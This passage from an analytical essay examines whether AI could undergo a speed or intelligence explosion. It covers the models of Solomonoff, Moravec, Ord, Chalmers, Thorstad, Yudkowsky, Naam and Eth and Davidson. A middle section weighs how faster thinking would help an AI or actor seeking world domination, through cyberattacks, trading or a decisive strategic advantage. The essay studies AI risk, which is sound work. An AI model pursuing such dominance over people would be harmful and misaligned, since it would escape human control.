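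In these equations the community becomes infinitely large at a finite date for any positive level of spending. This takes between four and five years if a year's spending at the starting price could buy the equivalent of the whole human community. It takes about 11 years at a tenth of that spending and between 21 and 22 years at a hundredth, so a budget a hundred times smaller makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff guessed that by 2025 the hardware for 10,000 machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on would give the 11-year case. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought hundredfold growth in those 11 years very likely.

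In Solomonoff's model the number of researchers grows, whereas in Yudkowsky's they think faster. The difference matters if chip design contains long chains of dependent steps, because then doubling the number of designers would not halve the time. In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff argued that pooling computing power in one large machine would do better than adding separate researchers. The parts of such a machine could share ideas in full detail, while human scientists have to put theirs into words.

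### Moravec's weaker assumptions

Both versions require computing power to keep doubling for the same amount of research. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) tested how far the argument depends on this. He began by assuming that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their speed, then speed doubles each time the period left before a certain date halves. This matches the pattern in the four-year series and ends in a mathematical singularity, a point at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite.

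Moravec thought the opening assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker ones. The singularity remains if total computing power rises with the square of knowledge, but growth is only exponential if it rises in direct proportion.

The boundary lies somewhere between the two. Moravec (2003) looked for it in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* with a simpler equation, d*x*/d*t* = *x*^*p*. If *p* is exactly 1, *x* grows exponentially. Any larger value produces a singularity, after 1 unit of time if *p* is 2, 10 units if *p* is 1.1 and 100 units if *p* is 1.01. Moravec also found an equation between these cases, d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 + log *x*), where *x* grows much faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite.

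The programmer Hal Finney, quoted in Robin Hanson's (1999) mailing-list post *Re: Hans Moravec*, objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power. He argued that returns to research would diminish, and that coordinating ever more computers and people would waste some of their effort. Moravec's results limit this objection, because diminishing returns can delay a singularity for a long time but not prevent it as long as *p* stays above 1.

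### Generation time and Ord's theorem

In Moravec's equations, every improvement speeds up research at once. In practice, the AIs have to design a chip, a factory has to make it, and someone has to install it before the AIs run any faster. Ord calls the time this whole cycle takes the generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Microphone feedback works the same way. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl gets louder in steps about a tenth of a second long, because the sound has to travel that distance each time.

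Ord's theorem states when a process made up of such steps can reach a singularity. Let *T*ₙ be the duration of round *n* and *A*ₙ the level of capability after it. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many rounds take place before that date.

Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period only if *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + ... has a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes concern infinitely many steps in a finite time. Rounds of 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on meet the condition because they add up to four years. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on also become arbitrarily short, but they fail the condition because their total grows without limit. The total is nearly three years after ten rounds and passes ten years after about 12,400.

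The gains must also add up to more than any finite amount, which Ord calls the boundlessness condition. If successive rounds added ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, capability would rise by at most 1, however many rounds there were. The theorem is that capability reaches a singularity if and only if the process meets both conditions.

A process that fails one condition cannot compensate by exceeding the other. Ord gives the example of a loop whose rounds last 1/*n* and multiply capability by 2 to the power of its current level. Capability grows extremely fast but never reaches a singularity. A loop whose rounds last 1/*n*^1.01 does reach one, even if each round adds only 1/*n*, because its rounds shorten slightly faster.

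This is why a shrinking doubling time is not enough for a speed explosion. A loop's doubling time depends on how long each round takes and how much each round achieves, so it can fall towards zero while the rounds stay the same length. In the following example, every round takes six months, but each multiplies capability by twice as much as the one before.

| Round | Gain in the round | Level reached | Months elapsed | Doubling time in the round |
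|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ×2 | 2 | 6 | 6 months |
| 2 | ×4 | 8 | 12 | 3 months |
| 3 | ×8 | 64 | 18 | 2 months |
| 4 | ×16 | 1,024 | 24 | 1.5 months |
| 5 | ×32 | 32,768 | 30 | 1.2 months |
| 6 | ×64 | 2,097,152 | 36 | 1 month |

The doubling time eventually falls below any given length, but only two rounds fit into each year, so the level is finite on every date. In models without delays, growth like this occupies only a narrow range between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord finds that once rounds take time, faster-than-exponential growth normally stays finite in this way.

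The theorem is not very reassuring, since capability in the table grows two-million-fold in three years without a singularity. Ord accepts this and adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year. The theorem is more useful for deciding what to measure. Growth rates over a limited period are not enough to tell whether an explosion will continue, so Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for training new models.

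### How short a round can get

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Loops that improve AI vary greatly in length. Replacing the lithography used for the most advanced chips might take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. But an AI could take only seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software that supplies it with tools and instructions. The shortest loops change only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of improvements quickly if the rest stays the same.

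Suppose the first round of chip development takes 24 months, with 18 months of design work by AIs and 6 months of fabrication, which faster thinking cannot shorten. If each new chip doubles the AIs' speed, the second round takes 9 months of design and 6 of fabrication. The table compares this with a loop in which the whole round speeds up.

| Round | Length if everything speeds up | Length with 6 months of fixed fabrication |
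|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 15 months |
| 3 | 6 months | 10.5 months |
| 4 | 3 months | 8.25 months |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 7.1 months |
| 10 | 1.4 days | 6.0 months |
| Total for 10 rounds | 48 months | 96 months |

Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a job cannot go faster, and the rest goes *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*). Here *f* is a quarter, so even with infinitely fast designers, a round would still take a quarter of its original time. Sotala and Yampolskiy's point that the human share of research limits its pace is an instance of the same law.

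After ten rounds, the AIs in the example would think roughly a thousand times as fast as they did at first, and six months of fabrication would seem to them like 500 years. They could use the wait to plan several chip generations ahead, which might make each new chip a bigger improvement. But these plans would not make them any faster until a factory had made the chips.

Ord expects an explosion with this kind of floor to pass through four phases. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at its usual rate. As AI takes over, rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, provided that each round still improves capability by the same proportion. Finally, capability approaches some ceiling and levels off. In the chip example, the doubling time falls from 24 months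 to 6. Over ten years, that would mean a million-fold improvement instead of a 32-fold one.

### Physical limits, factories and experiments

Physical limits on computing speed seem to be far away. Sandberg estimates that current computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly than ordinary matter allows. Above about 10¹⁵ transitions a second, the energy involved would start to break chemical bonds. A 100,000-fold increase in speed is about 17 doublings. In the pure four-year series, the seventeenth round would take 16 minutes, so the process would be almost over before it reached physical limits. Forethought estimates that better chip technology could increase the effective computing power available for AI about a million times, but this measures total capacity, not speed.

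Chip factories are a more serious obstacle. If fabrication added a fixed six months to each round, 17 doublings would take eleven and a half years. The actual delay depends on what the developer needs. Forethought estimated in 2025 that factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but would take about 12 months to make as many chips as already exist. The 12-month figure is rough, based on how quickly AI chip revenue has doubled at NVIDIA, the leading supplier. A developer that wanted faster chips only for its own chip-designing AIs could get them sooner. If the new chips required new factories, the delay would be years.

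Sotala and Yampolskiy agree that a rapid speed explosion needs largely automated chip manufacturing, but reply that this automation may already exist by the time someone develops AGI. If it cut the fixed part of each round from six months to one, the 17 doublings would take about four and a half years, which is close to the time for the pure series. But automation mainly removes the time spent waiting for people. A robot can load a furnace as soon as it is free, but the silicon wafers must still spend the same time inside. The reply is therefore strong only if human labour, rather than the physical process, causes most of the delay.

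Better software can also make an AI run faster without new chips. The main delay then is training, which Forethought put at about three months for a leading model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that if training runs lasted 100 days at the start, a software intelligence explosion would take about three times as long as it would without retraining. That would be more than ten months, unless the estimate's other inputs were very extreme. With 30-day runs, it would take about twice as long as without retraining, or more than seven months.

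Forethought concludes, in what it calls a rough research note, that retraining would not stop progress from accelerating. In its theoretical analysis, training runs gradually get shorter as software improves. Ord expects them to reach a minimum length at some point, which would end the acceleration. The two views are compatible if that minimum is short, because much progress could happen before training runs reached it.

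Research also needs experiments, and many of them take a fixed amount of time. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however fast its designers think. Sandberg adds that a faster mind has worse access to the physical world in some respects. A sensor that takes readings a thousand times as often collects a thousandth of the light in each one, so noise can obscure the signal. Motors and other moving parts respond slowly, and they become slower relative to the machine's thinking as it speeds up.

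Some writers think experiments hold back research less than this suggests. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, who believes that companies are limited more by a shortage of capable researchers than by their ability to run physical experiments. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article from the technology think tank IEET, likewise treats the depth and speed of human thought as the limiting step until AI can do advanced research. That may well be true today, but by Amdahl's law, experiments would take up a growing share of each round as thinking sped up. Even if they hardly matter at first, they could eventually determine how long each round takes.

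### What speed alone would give an actor seeking dominance

Speed helps most where everything happens inside computers. Sandberg describes financial markets in which the fastest trader takes most of the profit, and cites a claim that a one-millisecond advantage is worth between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Cyberattacks could also favour the fastest actor, since an attacker that finds and uses a weakness within minutes leaves human defenders no time to repair it. More generally, an actor that thinks faster has a better chance of inventing an offensive technology before anyone has a defence against it.

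Speed would also give an AI more time to think in a crisis. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington. An AI that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would experience this as three weeks, but it would receive no more radar data than a person would. Fast decisions may therefore rest on very little evidence. In 2013 the Israeli military posted a message about the 1973 Yom Kippur War, and oil prices jumped because automated traders reacted before anyone had checked what the message meant.

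Speed would help an actor seeking world domination turn research into plans before rivals could adapt, which is one requirement of a decisive strategic advantage. It would help much less with building what the plans called for, such as a missile shield. An actor with only speed might do catastrophic damage through computer networks, and so have a major strategic advantage, but it would also need fast factories to replace its rivals' armed forces.

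The shortest possible round also affects how far a leader could pull ahead. Suppose a rival runs through the pure four-year series six months behind the leader. After three and a half years, the leader is twice as fast as the rival. Eleven days before the end of the fourth year, it is 32 times as fast. If rounds cannot get shorter than six months, the leader eventually stays only about twice as fast. The rival could also close that gap by buying the leader's chips, unless the leader or its suppliers refused to sell them.

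A very fast actor might have trouble staying unified. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70 percent of the speed of light, so a message takes nearly a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth. To an AI running a million times faster than a person, that would feel like more than a day. Sandberg compares large, fast systems to empires whose provinces can rebel before news reaches the capital. An AI with copies on several continents would have to let them make many decisions on their own, and they might come to want different things.

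## The argument for an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion would come from better minds, not just faster ones. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, made the argument for it in a short passage in 1965.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people. It could build a machine better than itself, and that machine would be a better designer still and could do the same. Good concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

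Good compared the machine with individual people, but large teams build modern AI, and a machine that is better than each member might still be worse than the whole team. Its owner could probably solve this by running many copies. A more serious gap is that Good's argument does not show how much better each machine would be than the one before it. If the improvements shrink quickly enough, later machines will never be much more capable than the first.

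### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers turned Good's passage into a formal argument. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
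3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument doesn't require a fast takeoff. Each premise also assumes there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others.

Chalmers supports premise 1 by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it faster. He also expects scientists could eventually emulate a brain. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. Because of the progress since then, most of the dispute is now about what would happen after human-level AI.

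Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproducing does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is more promising, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

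To support premise 3, Chalmers imagines a series of AIs, each significantly more intelligent than the one that made it. The series continues only if each increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the argument's most crucial assumption.

### The proportionality thesis

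If the thesis holds and each AI is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, the 49th will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the system that began the series. Chalmers also describes how the thesis might fail. A gain of 10 percent might lead to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, in which case intelligence would never rise by more than about 21 percent in total. Intelligence could also rise without limit but too slowly to matter in practice. If the gains were 10 percent, then a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, a hundredfold improvement would take more than 10¹⁹ rounds.

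The thesis only has to hold for one kind of AI that people can build, and only for as many rounds as it takes to reach superintelligence.

As evidence for the thesis, Chalmers suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing's work led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing important. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this evidence is too weak. Turing worked when computing was new and the easiest discoveries were still available, so we can learn little from his success about the fiftieth round of improvement. Many of his contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, in which case intelligence and design ability are different things. Both criticisms seem right, so the example gives the thesis little support, but they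 do not show that the thesis is false.

The argument mixes claims that follow from definitions or arithmetic with claims about the world:

| Claim | Kind |
|---|---|
| People can build human-level AI | Empirical |
| They can extend the method to build AI+ | Empirical |
| Greater intelligence brings proportionately greater ability to design intelligence | Empirical, once there is a scale of intelligence |
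| Enough proportionate gains add up to any chosen multiple of human intelligence | Mathematical |
| That multiple deserves the name "superintelligence" | Conceptual |
| The gains carry over to abilities that matter, such as science or warfare | Empirical |
| No defeater stops the series | Empirical |

Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. People might decide not to build such systems, or AIs might decide not to build successors. When he discussed this at the US Military Academy at West Point, the consensus was that the United States would not prevent the research, because a foreign power might then build such systems first.

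### Returns on reinvested cognition

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) replaces the proportionality thesis with the question of what an AI gets back when it invests its cognitive work. The AI can use this work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it do more cognitive work. Yudkowsky calls this gain the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

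He illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called *k*. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In Chicago *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If all the neutrons had appeared immediately, the same *k* would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. The speed of such a process therefore depends on how long each generation takes as well as on its returns.

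Yudkowsky uses *k* as a metaphor to distinguish three views of AI:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Each further gain takes exponentially more work, so reinvestment soon stops paying.
- In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1. AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and no single AI contributes more than a small part of the progress.
- In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the returns come quickly. An AI improves its own software and gains access to more computers, without first having to build chip factories.

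An intelligence explosion can fizzle abruptly. Suppose *w* units of work bring a gain of log₂ *w* units. A thousand units of work would bring a gain of 9.97. If the AI added that gain to its work and tried again, it would gain 9.98.

Yudkowsky argues for an intelligence explosion, partly on the basis of human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become exponentially harder to produce. He admits that this account is extremely simplified. Human inventors have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to expand or speed up its hardware. This comparison is more persuasive, but it shows only that an AI could reinvest its discoveries in a way people can't, not how much it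 would gain.

Bostrom's version, as Thorstad presents it, is a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose an AI does all the design work, so that optimization power equals its intelligence, *I*, which starts at 1. The table shows how many years the AI would take to reach higher levels of intelligence in three cases.

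| Intelligence reached | Recalcitrance falls (1/*I*) | Recalcitrance stays at 1 | Recalcitrance rises (*I*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 2.1 | 7 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 2.8 | 15 |
| 1,024 | just under 1 | 6.9 | 1,023 |

If recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential. If it falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, intelligence in the model becomes infinite after one year. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the AI gains one unit a year forever, because its greater ability only offsets the greater difficulty. Bostrom used the falling case in his illustration, in which intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

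### Whether intelligence has a scale

These models all assume that intelligence can be measured by a single number. Some critics deny this, and even if they are wrong, nobody has agreed on the units. Suppose three successive AIs score 10, 100 and 1,000 on some test. On a logarithmic scale they would score 1, 2 and 3, so the same progress would look linear instead of exponential. Chalmers accepts that for almost any scale on which his argument works, there is another on which it fails. He therefore restricts it to scales that fit our ordinary judgements of intelligence, a rather vague standard.

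This problem affects some of Thorstad's own evidence, a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves in the same way, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

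The chess and Go results, however, use Elo ratings, which Ord explains are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years is therefore improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are equally correct, and we can't infer from either how well the program would do AI research.

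Some features of growth in intelligence do not depend on the scale used to measure it. If intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date, so does its logarithm. But an infinite value may not mean unlimited intelligence. An AI's average time between mistakes, for example, could become infinite because it stopped making mistakes on a certain set of tasks. Ord says the same of the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The time horizon measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. An infinite time horizon would not imply that the AI was as intelligent as a person in every respect.

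Chalmers's best reply is an alternative argument that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. It requires some ability, *G*, such that an increase in *G* brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with *G*. It also requires another ability, *H*, that people care about and that increases with *G*. For example, *G* might be programming skill and *H* scientific reasoning. This makes the question more concrete, but researchers would have to establish separately whether programming skill improves science, persuasion or military planning.

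Ord points out that many recent models similarly measure how efficiently AI uses computing power. An AI that needs half as much computing power for the same work can do twice as much on the same chips, so efficiency has a natural unit. Ord calls the result a labour explosion, because the AIs become more numerous or faster but not necessarily more intelligent. He treats these models as something of a lower bound, because AIs could also put some of their effort into becoming more intelligent. But even unlimited computing power might not make an AI good at everything, since current training methods work best where a computer can check the answers.

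### Whether improvements get harder too quickly

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest take longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same problem, because it comes from the subject rather than the researchers.

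Chip research is the closest example. Bostrom used Moore's law to argue that recalcitrance falls. He reasoned that if capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, each unit of improvement must have taken less and less effort. But according to the economic research Thorstad cites, keeping Moore's law going took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

The same figures can support either side, depending on whether improvement is measured in doublings or in added transistors. One doubling every two years gives about 21 doublings over those 43 years, a gain of two to three million times. The research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold, but the research needed for each added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for a fixed amount of improvement, and by that definition it fell greatly.

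An explosion depends on whether the researchers improve faster than the problem gets harder. An eighteenfold rise in research over 21 doublings of chip performance means that each doubling took about 15 percent more research than the one before. If AIs did the research and each doubling doubled their output, each would take a little under 60 percent as long as the last, even though it was harder. If each doubling raised their output by only 10 percent, the next would take about 5 percent longer. A reader who commented on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, made the general point that improvements can accelerate even if every doubling is harder than the last.

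Thorstad's case therefore depends more on how much useful thinking extra computing power produces. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. This is persuasive about intelligence, but it matters less for how much research AIs can do, because more powerful chips can run more copies of them.

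The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to build factories and run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) says an explosion can happen only if AI improves itself faster than new ideas become harder to find, and notes that sceptics expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to hold research back.

### Naam's argument from computational complexity

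The science-fiction author Ramez Naam argues that designing a mind may be a problem that gets much harder as it gets bigger. Chemists today can buy trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they could in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still difficult. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take about four times as much work for a system twice the size.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern quotes Naam's calculation that if the difficulty of designing intelligence rises with its square, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. This can't be right, because the team was half as intelligent as the AI and still built it.

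Naam's second post uses a better rule. A designer at level 1 can build an AI at level 2, which is four times as hard as building one at level 1. The level 2 AI can do twice as much work as its designer, enough to reach level 2.8. The next AIs reach 3.4 and 3.7, and the series approaches a limit of 4. Naam concludes that almost any difficulty that rises faster than intelligence would prevent a runaway.

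The ceiling at 4 comes from assuming that every designer starts from scratch and has the same amount of time. Engineers normally improve existing designs. An AI that works this way only has to do the additional work between one level and the next. Intelligence then rises without a ceiling, as in the last column of the table above, but it rises steadily, so Naam would still be right that there was no explosion.

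Gwern's main reply is that results about computational difficulty usually concern exact solutions in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. Chess and Go are also computationally hard, yet machines far surpass people at both. An AI designer could also accept approximations, change the problem or use more computers, whereas Naam's second post assumes a fixed amount of computing.

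These replies show that an AI could become much more capable than people even if it had to solve hard problems, but not that each AI would find it easier than the last to design a successor. Showing that would require evidence about AI research itself, which neither Naam nor Gwern gets from complexity theory. Hertling's (2014) friendly rebuttal to Naam, *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, compares the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

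### How long the growth would have to last

Even if AI research accelerates at first, the acceleration may not last. Thorstad argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion have to show that growth would stay exponential or faster while intelligence increased by several orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the projection Thorstad cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

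The commenter on *Summary* who made the point about harder doublings also replies that growth has accelerated over most of human history, so expecting further acceleration is hardly extraordinary. The population example answers this well, because the 1960 model extended just such a trend. But population growth slowed largely because richer families chose to have fewer children. An AI company that gets richer can buy chips and run more AIs, so its growth might not slow for this reason. Other limits would still apply, including the supply of electricity and the physics of transistors, which Thorstad notes are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

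It is harder to say where such limits would stop an explosion. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought humans close to the highest possible intelligence. Ord agrees that AI could go well beyond humans but lists several lower limits, such as the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow. An explosion might end at one of these, far below the highest possible intelligence.

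Some of the disagreement is about how much growth would count. Another reader of the digest asked why a few days of explosive growth would not be enough, since humans might no longer control their future afterwards. A reply said that growth which soon stopped would be impressive, like population growth between 1800 and 2000, but not a break in history. The reader's test seems better for judging danger, because a decisive strategic advantage depends on how far an AI is ahead of everyone else. A short burst of growth could be enough if nobody caught up in time.

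More recent defences tend to make weaker claims than the one Thorstad attacks. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but considers it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues only that accelerating improvement is plausible. It cites one estimate of a 50% chance that AI will make growth about ten times faster by the end of the century, and another of a more than 50% chance of a century's technological progress in a decade. Thorstad explicitly separates such claims about economic and technological growth from the one he attacks, and says they merit serious consideration.

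Someone could therefore accept most of Thorstad's criticism and still expect a dangerously fast takeoff. Thorstad adds that slower growth would give other projects more time to compete and society more time to react, so it would be harder to argue that one AI could rule the world.

### A few deep insights or many small ones

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the intelligence explosion in a series of blog posts in 2008. One disagreement was about where progress comes from. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into how minds work could make an AI far more capable. Hanson thought that large insights were rare and that most progress, in AI as elsewhere, came from accumulating many small improvements and pieces of knowledge.

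The history of chips fits Hanson's view fairly well, since it took a growing research effort over decades to sustain a steady rate of improvement. Bostrom considered whether one clever software insight might produce superintelligence in a single leap. Thorstad replies that this is possible but that Bostrom gives no evidence for it. Yudkowsky can appeal to human evolution, where changes to the brain over a fairly short period enormously increased what humans could do. But evolution may have made many small changes during that time, so this does not settle the matter.

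If Hanson is right, progress could still be very fast, because many AIs could look for small improvements at the same time. But one laboratory would be less likely to pull ahead than if progress came from a single deep insight, which it could keep secret. Thousands of small improvements would normally come from many firms and universities, and no laboratory would have more than a fraction of them. Yudkowsky describes a view, which he roughly attributes to Hanson, that any one AI would contribute little compared with the research of a world of seven billion people. That would no longer be true if one laboratory could run enough AIs to do more research than everyone else combined.

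## When automated AI research would sustain its own acceleration

A laboratory could do more AI research than everyone else combined if it ran enough AI systems as researchers and their discoveries kept speeding up later research. Economists have long studied how the growth of technology depends on the number of researchers and on what they have already discovered. Their models give a condition under which automated research would keep accelerating, and several groups have tried to check it against data on AI.

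### The equation for the growth of ideas

Most of this work starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. As Ord writes it, the central equation is:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1 − β)

In Jones's model, *A* is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually stands for the efficiency of software. The other terms determine how fast *A* grows:

- *L* is the number of researchers.
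- δ (delta) is a constant that sets how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they are only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a research staff of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the staff adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

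Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, δ*L*^λ *A*^(−β). If β is positive, this rate falls as technology improves, unless the number of researchers grows. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to population growth, which kept supplying more researchers.

### From human researchers to AI

Suppose AI can do everything that a human AI researcher does. The amount of research labour is then *C*, the computing power that runs the AI researchers, times *A*, the efficiency of their software. With *CA* in place of *L*, the equation becomes:

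d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ *A*^(1 + λ − β)

The growth rate is now δ*C*^λ *A*^(λ − β). Better software still makes the next idea harder to find, but it also enlarges the research workforce. If the hardware stays the same, the growth rate rises when λ is greater than β and falls when λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to software research, or *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, is exponential if *r* is exactly 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1. (Ord uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

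Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe *r* as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. They illustrate it with a toy model in which each AI writes one research paper a month. Enough papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run twice as many AIs. The table extends their two examples by a round or two. In the fizzle, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, and in the explosion it needs one and a half times as many.

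| AIs at work | Papers needed, fizzle | Months, fizzle | Papers needed, explosion | Months, explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both examples. In the fizzle, *r* is about 0.63, and each doubling takes 50 percent longer than the last. In the explosion, *r* is about 1.7, and each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so the model reaches infinity after eight months. Doublings get faster only if the number of papers needed rises less than twofold each time, because the workforce doubles too.

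Eth and Davidson also calculate how long later doublings would take if the first took a month. If *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If *r* is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. These figures don't account for duplicated effort. If λ were 0.5 and *r* still 3, each doubling would take 79 percent as long as the last instead of 63 percent. For a given *r*, duplication slows an explosion but does not prevent it.

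The equations also leave out generation time, so, as Ord showed, real progress could accelerate without ever reaching a mathematical singularity.

### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does any of the research. If software efficiency and research effort have both been growing steadily, *r* is the ratio of their growth rates. For example, if efficiency doubles every eight months and the number of researchers doubles every twelve, *r* is 1.5.

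Eth and Davidson measure efficiency mainly in language models. One study found that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An informal analysis of prices found that the cost of running a model of given quality halved every 3.6 months, though part of the drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency in both training and running models doubles about every six months. They conclude that software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing.

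Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts their range for *r* at 1 to 4 and lists several other estimates. They come from Ege Erdil and colleagues, from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and from a 2025 follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

| Source | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
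| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
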